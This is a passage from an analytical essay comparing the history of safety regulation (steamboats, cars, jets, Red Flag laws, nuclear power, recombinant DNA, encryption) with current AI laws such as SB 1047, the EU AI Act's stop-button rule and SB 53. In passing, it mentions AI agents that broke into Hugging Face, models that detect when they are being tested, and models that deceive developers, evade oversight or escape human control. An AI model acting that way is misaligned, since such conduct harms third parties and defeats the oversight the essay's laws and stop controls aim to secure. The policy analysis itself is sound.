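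Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, changed that. His book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965, accused carmakers of knowingly selling dangerous designs. General Motors hired private detectives to look into his life, and in March 1966 its president had to apologise to him at a Senate hearing. The company's attempt to discredit him probably did more for car safety than the book had. That September, President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which allowed the federal government to set safety standards for all new cars. From 1968, new cars had to have seat belts, steering columns that collapsed in a crash rather than spearing the driver, and other protective features.

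Langlois and colleagues reproduce a series of death rates that covers the decades before and after the Act.

| Period | US deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles |
| --- | --- |
| 1923–27 | 18.2 |
| 1943–47 | 10.5 |
| 1957 | 6.0 |
| 1967 | 5.5 |
| 1977 | 3.4 |
| 1987 | 2.6 |

The rate had already fallen by 70 percent before the federal standards took effect. It fell by about 3.4 percent a year between the mid-1920s and 1957, and by about 3.6 percent a year between 1967 and 1987, so the long-run trend barely changed after the Act. But the decline had slowed to less than 1 percent a year in the decade before the Act, and it sped up to almost 5 percent a year in the decade after. The Act doesn't explain all of that improvement, because Congress also introduced a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour in 1974 to save fuel, and roads and emergency medicine were improving too.

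Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) is probably the best-known attack on safety rules. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without the required devices. Peltzman used the pattern of deaths before the Act to predict deaths afterwards, and found no overall reduction. He argued that drivers who felt safer took more risks. There was some sign that fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents. If he was right, the standards had shifted part of the harm from car buyers to other people.

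Other researchers soon disputed this. Leon Robertson reported in 1981 that cars built after the standards had much lower death rates than those built before. In 1984 the economists Robert Crandall and John Graham found signs that drivers did take more risks, but not enough to cancel out the benefits. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied the later state laws that required people to wear seat belts, and reported in 2003 that greater belt use saved lives, though fewer than the government had claimed. They found no significant evidence of riskier driving.

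Peltzman was right that engineers can overestimate safety gains if they ignore how people respond, but the later evidence is against his claim that the response cancelled those gains. The belt laws also show that a design rule has limited effect if people don't use the device it requires. Carmakers had been installing belts for years, but in the early 1980s only about one American driver in seven wore one. Wearing them became normal only after the states began fining people who didn't.

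### Aircraft

LeCun relies on the history of aviation when he compares AI to turbojets, and it supports him in one important respect, which is that jet travel became very safe. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague estimated in 2024 that an airline passenger's risk of dying, worldwide, fell from about 1 in 350,000 per flight in 1968–77 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Engineers and airlines did most of the detailed work, but under close government supervision.

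The American aviation industry had asked for that supervision. In the early 1920s almost anybody could build a plane and charge passengers to fly in it, and industry leaders believed that people would be too frightened to fly unless the government set standards. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required licences for pilots and certificates for aircraft. It also required the government to investigate accidents and publish their causes, so that companies could learn from each other's crashes.

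The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, began carrying passengers in May 1952. In January 1954 one broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba, and all 35 people on board died. The airline grounded its Comets while engineers made dozens of changes to deal with possible causes such as an engine fire. It resumed flights on 23 March without knowing why the first one had broken up. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples and killed 21 people.

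The authorities then withdrew the Comet's permission to fly, and government scientists at Farnborough set out to find the cause. They put a whole Comet fuselage in a tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate the pressure changes of each flight. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the cabin split at the corner of a window. Repeated stretching had caused metal fatigue, tiny cracks that grew until the metal gave way.

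De Havilland had tested for this kind of failure, and its test section had survived more than 16,000 cycles. But the company had earlier put the same section under unusually high pressure, which happened to make the metal more resistant to fatigue. British regulators had accepted the design, so pre-market approval had failed as well. The effective measures were the power to ground every Comet and the independent investigation that followed. Its findings were available to other manufacturers, including Boeing, whose first jet airliner entered service in 1958.

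LeCun's comparison works better for the engines. Jet engines became so reliable that regulators relaxed a rule that had generally kept twin-engined airliners within an hour's flight of an airport, in case one engine failed. In 1985 the American Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began letting approved planes fly up to two hours away, and in 1988 it extended this to three. To qualify for three hours, a type of plane had to average no more than about one engine shutdown per 50,000 hours of engine operation. Engineers made the engines reliable, but the planes had to pass the regulator's test before airlines could profit from that reliability.

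No country has flown large numbers of jets without regulation, so nobody can measure regulation's effect on their safety as Langlois and colleagues did for steamboats. The best evidence comes from occasions when supervision was weak. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, which had new software that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The second crew stopped the software by cutting power to the motor it was using, but by then the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel and bring the nose back up.

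### Stop controls on boilers, mowers and cars

A few laws have required a machine to have a way of stopping or limiting itself. The steamboat Acts contain an early example. A safety valve lets steam out before the pressure can burst the boiler, but captains in a hurry wanted to keep the pressure high. The 1838 Act ordered the crew to open the valve whenever the boat stopped or face a $200 fine, so safety depended on the people with the most reason to ignore it.

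The 1852 Act let inspectors take one valve "wholly from the control of all persons engaged in navigating such vessel". It also required plugs made of an alloy that would melt if the boiler got too hot, letting the steam escape without anyone having to act. In 1871 Congress added steam registers, also out of the crew's reach, that recorded every time the pressure went over the limit. Casper and Mindermann's advice to build an AI agent's stop mechanism where the agent can't alter it follows the same principle.

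The valve limited the pressure without stopping the boat, so it is closer to a spending limit than an off switch. Nobody has measured how many lives it saved on its own, and Langlois and colleagues attribute most of the 1852 Act's effect to the pressure tests. Such devices could also be unpopular with the people who had to use them. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes the resistance to one of them, the Evans patent safety guard, which the Treasury introduced on the boats.

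Lawn mowers have a true stop control, which halts the blade when the user lets go of the handle. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which wrote the rule requiring it, estimated that mower blades injured about 77,000 Americans a year in the 1970s. The cheapest way to stop the blade was to stop the engine, but users would then have to pull a cord to restart it every time they paused to move a branch. The Commission expected people to get fed up and tie the control down, so its original rule allowed this design only on mowers with a powered starter. Manufacturers objected to the expense, and in 1981 Congress made the Commission accept engines that users restart by hand if the mower met certain other conditions, such as having the starter cord close to the handle. The rule took effect in 1982.

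Public annoyance had already ended one car safety requirement. Federal rules led carmakers to fit most 1974 models with an interlock that prevented the car from starting until the people in the front had fastened their seat belts. A bag of groceries or a dog on the passenger seat sometimes kept the car from starting too. Drivers complained to Congress and disconnected the device. By the end of October 1974, Congress had banned the government from requiring interlocks and had limited any compulsory seat-belt buzzer to eight seconds.

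## Which histories point the other way, and how well do they fit AI?

The American seat-belt interlock lasted about a year. Britain kept a much more restrictive law on road vehicles for three decades, and opponents of AI regulation often cite it as a warning. They also cite nuclear power, which public fear held back, and encryption, which the US government tried and failed to contain. Genetic engineering is a more encouraging example, because the scientists restrained themselves.

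### The Red Flag laws

The Locomotives Act of 1865 required a crew of three for any self-propelled vehicle on a British road. One had to walk at least 60 yards ahead carrying a red flag. The Act limited speed to 4 miles per hour in the country and 2 in towns. Parliament was thinking of traction engines, steam-powered machines of up to 14 tons that hauled loads and ploughed fields. They frightened horses and blocked narrow lanes, and some had already killed people.

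The flag required by the 1865 Act was partly an attempt to make road engines tolerable by day, although the usual story is that Parliament panicked and cost Britain its lead in making cars. An 1861 Act had helped the engines by giving them legal recognition and ending discriminatory tolls, and their numbers then grew faster, according to *The Losing Battle, 1861–81* (Nicholson, 1982). But it also let opponents apply for daytime bans. Agnew, a historian of the dispute, notes that under a ban a farmer couldn't even move a ploughing engine by road from one field to another in daylight. The 1865 Act followed a campaign over these bans.

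Parliament also dropped the flag earlier than most people think, in 1878, according to Motor Sport's *Red Flag* (2014). That was 18 years before the London-to-Brighton motor run that supposedly celebrated its end. The speed limits remained, and somebody still had to walk in front of the vehicle. In January 1896 a constable in Kent saw William Arnold drive past in an imported Benz at about 8 miles per hour, and took half an hour to catch him. Arnold's fines on four charges came to 8 shillings, and costs brought the bill to more than £4. Later that year Parliament exempted vehicles under three tons from these rules and let them travel at up to 14 miles per hour.

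The economist James Foreman-Peck argues in *‘Technological Lock-in’ and the Power Source for the Motor Car* that the Red Flag laws markedly reduced the incentive to invent in Britain, because few entrepreneurs will develop a product for a market so tightly restricted by law. In *An American and European Technological Difference* (2019), he adds that patents then held the industry back further and left much of the market to French imports. Other historians give the Red Flag laws little weight and blame the habits of British engineering firms.

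British law can have delayed petrol cars by only about ten years, not thirty, because Daimler and Benz developed their petrol engines and cars in Germany in the mid-1880s. Britain's car industry also recovered quickly. Foreman-Peck counts 334 firms that started making cars in Britain between 1895 and 1904, compared with 322 in France, although the count doesn't show how many cars they made.

Germany restricted cars too, and in 1900 Berlin had only 24 registered private motor vehicles. Development moved to France, which had good roads and more tolerant officials. According to Foreman-Peck, no single government could suppress the car, because European countries were open to one another's products and engineers. A country with strict AI rules could similarly lose business without making the technology safer elsewhere.

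The worst fault in the 1865 Act was its broad definition. It covered every vehicle "propelled by Steam or any other than Animal Power", so light petrol cars later fell under rules written for 14-ton engines. The engines remained in use despite the rules, and in the 1890s perhaps 8,000 of them were hauling threshing machines around British roads.

A definition can also become too narrow. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have applied to AI models that took more than 10^26 computer operations and over $100 million to train. Analysts projected that the cost of that much computing would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. A model could therefore have fallen outside the law just because computing had become cheaper.

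### Nuclear power

People who agree that nuclear power grew too slowly disagree about why. Russell blames safety failures, saying that the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 severely curtailed the industry's growth. From 1991 to 2010, the world added about a tenth as much net nuclear capacity each year as it had just before Chernobyl. Italy abandoned nuclear power in 1990, and Belgium, Germany, Spain and Switzerland announced plans to do the same. Russell concludes that if AI developers don't control the risks, there will be no benefits.

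Others think the public and governments overreacted to nuclear power. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), the host, Spencer Greenberg, argues that governments slowed nuclear power to a crawl. His guest, Malo Bourgon, calls this a tragedy because people gave up a huge benefit without good reason. Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international agreement to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, so he isn't against regulation in general.

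Comparisons with other fuels support the charge of overreaction. By common estimates, coal power causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power causes about 0.03, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. A country that burned more coal because it feared reactors probably made its people less safe.

Neither reading explains the whole decline. Reactors take years to build, so many that opened just before Chernobyl were ordered in the early or middle 1970s. By the time of Three Mile Island, American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors, because construction costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Russell's figure therefore includes a slump that began before any of his three accidents.

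On either reading, though, one operator's accident hurt business for the rest of the industry, including Italian utilities that had nothing to do with Chernobyl. An operator that skimps on safety puts every company's reputation at risk but bears only part of the loss, so careful companies have a selfish reason to want rules for careless ones. The same applies to AI developers, who could all face harsh restrictions after an accident at one company, whether or not the restrictions made sense.

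In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power, because the damage from nuclear power accidents was local and caused a backlash. They expect countries to have similarly little reason to neglect AI safety in order to compete. The comparison works for an AI system that runs a local hospital badly, but less well for an agent that can break into computers in another country.

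### Why scientists could restrain themselves at Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that modified microbes might escape and cause cancer. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study, describes how leading scientists stopped some of their own experiments and asked the US National Academy of Sciences for advice. A committee then called for a voluntary worldwide pause on certain experiments. Paul Berg, one of the scientists involved, said that university and industrial laboratories everywhere observed the pause.

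In 1975 about 140 people, including lawyers, journalists, officials and five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next. They agreed that the research should continue under restrictions, some of which closely resembled controllable design. Riskier experiments needed stricter containment, and for some work scientists had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

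In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines based on these ideas and barred some of the most dangerous experiments. The guidelines bound only institutions that took its money, though companies generally followed them too. The agency relaxed them over the following years as experience suggested that the early fears were excessive.

Vermeer gives several reasons for this success. The researchers were a fairly small community with shared values, and they broadly agreed that the risk was real. They kept to technical questions about safety, which are easier to settle than ethical ones. They also trusted the bodies that coordinated the discussion. Another reason was probably that little money was at stake yet. Genentech, the first company to make the technique a commercial success, was founded only in 1976.

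Later attempts to restrain genetic engineering were less successful. By 2013 scientists had developed CRISPR-Cas9, a precise editing tool that made it practical to alter human embryos in ways their descendants would inherit. Many researchers called for a pause, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. A court later sent him to prison for three years. Vermeer counts this as a failure, partly because other researchers had known about the work and hadn't stopped it. Bourgon takes a more favourable view in Clearer Thinking. He says tens of thousands of people could do this work on their own, but hardly any do, because colleagues would shun them and they would lose their funding. Both descriptions are accurate. A taboo that almost everyone respects is valuable if each breach harms a few people, but it is poor protection if a single breach could harm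 millions.

Vermeer thought in 2024 that a pause in AI research would fail unless people first agreed on the risks. He noted that even many signatories of a 2023 open letter calling for a pause had ignored it, but acknowledged that a serious incident might change this. The break-in at Hugging Face has since made one of the dangers concrete, and the heads of rival companies have publicly supported slowing down. But unlike the biologists at Asilomar, they have investors to satisfy and paying customers who sued them within a week.

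### The failure to contain encryption

Until the 1970s, almost no one but governments used strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the key can read them. Then academics invented a practical way for strangers to exchange encrypted messages. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared that the technique would spread. It tried to get the National Science Foundation to stop funding the research, and warned the organisers of a conference that their meeting would break arms-export rules. The press accused the agency of harassing scientists, and Congress held hearings.

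The agency then began discussing its concerns with academics in 1979, and Vermeer reports that the two sides agreed on a limited review of research for risks to national security. This worked for a while, but the government stopped consulting regularly just as banks and online shops came to depend on encryption. For most of the next two decades it treated encryption as a munition. Companies couldn't sell a strong encryption product abroad unless it had an exemption for key escrow, which means keeping a spare key for the authorities.

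Customers abroad could buy strong encryption from foreign firms, and anyone determined to get it could find it. In 1996 the National Research Council concluded that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages. New legislation and free-speech lawsuits further weakened the export controls, and within a few years the government had dismantled most of them.

The policy probably did slow the spread of strong encryption. But it also made Americans less secure, because companies built deliberately weak "export-grade" codes into their products and often left them there. In 2015, long after the rules had changed, researchers found that attackers could trick some browsers and websites into using these codes.

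This is a warning about mandatory controls as well as export bans. A spare key helps the police only as long as criminals don't get it. An emergency override for an AI agent has the same weakness, so a regulator that requires one also needs to specify how the developer must protect it. Vermeer's own advice to policymakers is to be wary of any plan that depends heavily on controlling the spread of software or model weights.

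### What RAND's comparison concludes

Vermeer adds the internet to nuclear technology, encryption and genetic engineering, and compares the four on whether they pose risks to safety or security, whether they have both civilian and military uses, how hard it is to compete in developing them, and whether governments can control the physical things they depend on. Nuclear technology is dangerous, has civilian and military uses, is expensive to develop and needs materials that inspectors can track. Encryption also poses risks and has civilian and military uses, but it is cheap to develop and needs no such materials. The internet relied on plenty of physical equipment but seemed to pose little danger when it was designed.

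Vermeer concludes that if AI proves very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor, they could borrow from nuclear agreements and create an international inspection agency. If it poses little risk, they could leave most decisions to private standards bodies, as they did with the internet. If it is both dangerous and cheap to build, he prefers the cooperative methods used for genetic engineering to the aggressive controls that failed for encryption. He quotes another researcher's remark that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half", and doubts that any of these models will fit AI perfectly.

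In 2026 AI fits several of these descriptions at once. Training a leading model takes a huge number of specialised chips. In Clearer Thinking, Bourgon says that one company makes basically all of these chips and another builds the machines needed to make them. This slightly overstates the concentration, since China has its own chipmakers, but the supply is still far more concentrated than that of uranium ore. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, Bourgon thinks four powerful desktop computers may be enough to run it. A rule modelled on nuclear inspections could therefore work for training without controlling copies of published models.

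Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would work for long even for training, because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and better methods keep lowering the cost. They also argue that limiting AI to a few companies would make society more fragile, because one flaw could then affect everything built on the same model. Bourgon accepts part of this and expects limits on computing power to provide perhaps 10 or 20 more years, which people would still have to use well.

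### Choosing cases to fit the argument

Writers rarely choose their historical examples at random. Pinker cites falling accident rates, LeCun cites jets, and critics of regulation cite the red flag law. Vermeer says he chose his technologies mainly because influential people already wanted to copy how governments had handled them. That is a good reason to examine their proposals, but it doesn't produce a fair sample of technologies.

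The choice of dates matters as much as the choice of technology. The history of steamboats up to 1845 shows that a safety law can achieve almost nothing, but extending it to 1860 shows that one can save many lives. These arguments also seldom include technologies that never needed a law, or that people abandoned before anybody was harmed.

The table below compares the cases side by side, which makes it harder to cite them selectively. A physical bottleneck is something hard to copy or hide that an authority can inspect or withhold. A testable standard means there is a practical test for whatever the rule is meant to control. Willing rivals abroad are foreign makers ready to supply what domestic ones can't. Several entries are judgement calls.

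| Case | Visible accidents | Few makers | Physical bottleneck | Testable standard | Willing rivals abroad | Did the rules hold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steamboats, US, 1852 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Medicines, US, from 1938 | Sometimes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cars, US, from 1966 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jet aircraft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
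| Road engines, Britain, 1865 | Yes | No | Yes | Crude | Yes | Until 1896 |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes | Mostly, at a high price |
| Recombinant DNA, 1975 | No | Yes | Yes | In part | No | Yes |
| Encryption, US, to the 1990s | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI, 2026 | Some | At the frontier | For training only | In part | Yes | Too early to say |

Encryption is the only earlier case without a physical bottleneck, and the only one in which the rules collapsed while officials still wanted them. Accidents seem less essential than a bottleneck. The biologists acted before anyone was hurt, and steamboats exploded for years before Congress passed a law that worked. Eight hand-picked cases can't establish a general rule, but they suggest asking first what an inspector could physically get hold of.

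The table also shows that foreign competition doesn't always undermine a law. Volkswagen had to meet American safety standards to sell cars in America, so those standards didn't put American carmakers at a disadvantage at home. The encryption rules, by contrast, restricted what American firms could sell to foreigners, who could buy from other suppliers. Similarly, a country can require a stop control on every AI agent that businesses use within its borders, wherever the developer is based. A limit on how fast its own companies may train new models is much more exposed to foreign competition.

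American opponents of regulation usually cite competition with China. According to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a summary of an online talk, Russell has called this argument misplaced because China has "maybe the strictest AI regulation in the world". But in Clearer Thinking, Bourgon points out that Chinese companies are much more willing than American ones to publish their models' weights. Strict rules on Chinese chatbots don't help much when someone in the United States is running a published model.

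AI only partly shares the other features. Few companies can build the most capable models, though many can adapt a published one. Some accidents are visible, but even OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents' attack on Hugging Face. Testing a boiler meant checking whether it held under a set pressure, but nobody has an equally simple test for whether an agent will always obey a stop command.

### Where AI may break the pattern

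In his January talk, Russell asked his audience to imagine an aviation industry that bred giant birds to carry passengers. When the regulator asks for evidence of safety, the companies reply that they can't give any because they don't know how the birds work. Meanwhile, the birds "keep eating the passengers or dropping them in the ocean". Engineers specify a jet engine part by part and can usually trace a failure to one of those parts. Developers of language models choose the data and the training method but don't write the resulting behaviour. Stellar Moments reports that Russell concluded that training enormous black boxes may never support the guarantees people need, and that developers may have to build AI for high-stakes uses in another way.

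The comparison is a good one, but people have managed some things they didn't design. Victorian roads were full of bred animals that could bolt without warning, and one purpose of the red flag was to keep the horses calm. Doctors also prescribed aspirin for decades before anybody knew how it worked. A large trial can show that a drug is safe enough even if nobody knows its mechanism. A capable AI model is harder to test this way because it can sometimes detect that it is in a trial. Russell also notes that malicious users actively look for a model's weaknesses, a problem engineers don't face when they design for earthquakes.

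AI also develops faster than lawmakers revised the rules in these histories. Congress took 14 years to replace its first steamboat law and 32 to replace its first drug law, and Britain took 31 to free light cars from the rules of 1865. AI developers release new models every few months. Vermeer describes a dilemma that the writer David Collingridge identified in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't yet foresee its effects, and by the time they can, changing it has become expensive. With AI, the time between these two stages may be very short.

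Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even if inventions come quickly, people adopt them slowly. Electric power's effect on productivity figures wasn't clear until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. They expect most of AI's risks to arise when people use it, so slow adoption would give regulators time. This is reasonable for hospitals and banks, but slow adoption didn't protect Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it hadn't reached customers.

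Because software can be copied, the difference in speed is even greater. A steamboat with a bad boiler endangered the people on or near it, and its owner couldn't quickly build a thousand more. Stellar Moments reports Russell's argument that anyone can copy harmful software for free, send it anywhere instantly and publish it anonymously, while making advanced chips takes hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of equipment and tens of thousands of engineers. He therefore proposes building chips that check for proof that a program is safe before running it. Nobody can yet provide such proof for a large language model, so the chips would be of limited use until developers change how they build AI.

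Copying can also make faults easier to fix. If an AI company runs its model on its own computers, it can correct every customer's version in an afternoon, while a carmaker has to ask millions of owners to visit a garage. The AI company loses this advantage once the model's weights are public.

The most serious difference is that an AI failure might not leave a second chance. The Moselle, the sulfanilamide elixir and the Comet each killed people, and others then improved the rules or the design. Histories like these can only cover disasters that left someone to write about them. If a future AI system permanently escaped human control, there would be no later version to improve. Even with nuclear weapons, perhaps the closest comparison, the world saw what they could do when they destroyed two cities, and civilisation survived. Among the cases in the table, Asilomar is the best guide to this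 problem, because the scientists acted on a danger that nobody had yet seen.

According to Stellar Moments, Russell suggests that developers should have to show that the chance of causing human extinction is below about one in 100 million a year. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can calculate such a number. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from records of millions of crashes, but there are no comparable records for AI catastrophes, and experts' guesses vary enormously. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour measures that help no matter who is right about the risk, such as reporting incidents and strengthening defences. Russell could answer that if a company can't show its product is safe, that is a reason not to sell it, which is the view regulators already take of medicines.

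### Earlier technologies looked unprecedented too

People have often believed that a new technology was unlike anything before it, and many of their fears were wrong. Members of Parliament in 1865 had good reason to think that nothing like a traction engine had ever shared the road with horses. Berg's colleagues worried about cancer-causing microbes that never appeared. In the 1960s President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but Vermeer counts only ten that have ever had them, including South Africa, which gave them up.

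This record is a good reason to distrust anybody who sounds certain about AI, but it is weaker evidence that the dangers are small. Kennedy's prediction probably failed partly because governments took it seriously and negotiated a treaty to stop nuclear weapons spreading. When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the warning will look exaggerated, even if it led people to prevent the disaster.

The precautions also differed greatly in how much they held back the technology when the fears proved excessive. The pause before Asilomar lasted less than a year, and the National Institutes of Health could loosen its guidelines as scientists learned more. The 1865 rules kept restricting light petrol cars for about a decade after Benz built one, because changing them took another Act of Parliament.

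## What do laws now require of AI design?

Lawmakers have seldom written a particular AI design into law, partly because doing so risks repeating the mistake of 1865. A rule that suits today's models may be useless in a few years, and changing it takes another vote. California's legislature tried to mandate a design in 2024, but the governor vetoed the bill. The European Union requires a stop control for some uses of AI, but has postponed the duty until at least December 2027. The American laws aimed at frontier developers mostly require them to publish their plans and report serious accidents.

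### California's shutdown bill

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) came closest to a design rule for frontier developers. Before training a large enough model, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of the training, the model and any modified copies that the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to describe the conditions for a shutdown and consider whether one could disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have needed a way to switch off their customers' AI too.

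Because the duty began before training, it would have covered a company's internal tests as well as its products. But the bill set no time limit for a shutdown and no test of whether it worked, so "promptly" could have caused the same trouble as the word "sound" did in the steamboat law of 1838. The required shutdown would also have stopped every customer's invoice agent at once, without giving a clerk any way to halt one batch of payments.

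The bill sensibly exempted copies outside the developer's control from the shutdown duty, but this let a company escape part of the duty by giving its model away. Meta, which had published the weights of several models, objected to the bill anyway. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta vice president Rob Sherman wrote that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses" and rely on standards that didn't exist. His objection had some merit for downloadable models, because even the final version required developers to take reasonable care to stop modified copies from causing disasters.

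Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

### Europe's stop button

The EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them. Such systems include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

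The term "safe state" in the EU AI Act addresses what happens to half-finished work when somebody stops an agent, which SB 1047 left open. The Act lets makers decide how to reach a safe state, and European standards bodies are supposed to fill in the technical details. Delays to those standards were one reason for postponing the duties.

Whether Article 14 applies depends on what a system is used for, however capable its model is. Article 14 probably doesn't cover the invoice agent, because paying suppliers isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If the firm used the same agent to rank job applicants, the agent would need the stop control.

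A stop button also needs somebody who knows when to press it. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a complaint that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea". The Act partly addresses this by requiring makers to help the people in charge interpret the output and stay aware of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily. However, no design can ensure that those people pay attention.

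Most of these duties were to apply from August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 14 therefore does not yet prevent a European company from selling a hiring system with no stop button.

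### Europe's rules for the models themselves

Other duties in the AI Act already apply to the general-purpose models inside such systems. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computer operations poses a "systemic risk". Its provider must then assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed, while Meta refused.

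Loss of control is one of four risks that the code requires developers of the most capable models to assess, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Developers must consider whether a model could evade oversight, and whether it tends to deceive people or resist changes to its goals. They must also decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and go ahead with development or release only if the risk stays within that limit.

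The developer sets the level, which is also a weakness of voluntary safety frameworks. But it must send its framework and a report on each model to the European Commission, which can challenge them. The Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers give a developer a much stronger reason to take the assessment seriously than any American state law does.

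### What three American states require

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, is a disclosure rule adopted in place of the more ambitious SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, copy much of SB 53's wording. The governor of New York signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten one in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

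All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The main duties apply to companies that develop such models and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including how they deal with a model that gets around human oversight. They must also publish a summary of the catastrophic risks of each new frontier model, and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

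| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
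| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because the leading developers operate in all of them. That is probably true of paperwork, since a company is unlikely to write separate frameworks for Illinois and California.

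None of the three laws requires a stop control. However, they allow fines against a large developer that breaks its own framework, which gives some legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. If a developer promised in its framework to include a stop control that the agent couldn't alter, California's attorney general could sue the company for leaving it out. But the developer could delete the promise, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, when California's SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and nothing in the law prevented the change.

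#### Would the Hugging Face break-in count?

The laws define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. It also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

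Under these definitions, OpenAI may not have had to report the July break-in at Hugging Face to California. Nobody died, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The state would have to rely on the deception category, and lawyers could dispute whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and how much the catastrophic risk had increased.

Earlier drafts defined safety incidents more broadly. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the first version of New York's bill included a model acting without a user's request, or a critical failure of its controls, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. SB 1047 had a similar definition. The break-in would have met either definition much more easily. Both would have produced more false alarms, but officials would also have learned about failures while they were still fairly small.

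California softened SB 53 in other ways before passing it. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists several changes, such as keeping companies' assessments of their internal models from the public and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

#### Fines and audits

In the example of firms A and B, skipping controls was worth an extra $10 million to each firm. A fine of $1 million or $3 million wouldn't change that choice, even if the regulator caught every breach. The original $10 million maximum would only have matched the gain. A company could commit several violations at once, and bad publicity might cost it more than the fine, but a $1 million fine is only 0.2 percent of a year's revenue even for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

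Under SB 1047, if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a fine of 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. If that computing cost $500 million, the fines would be $50 million and $150 million.

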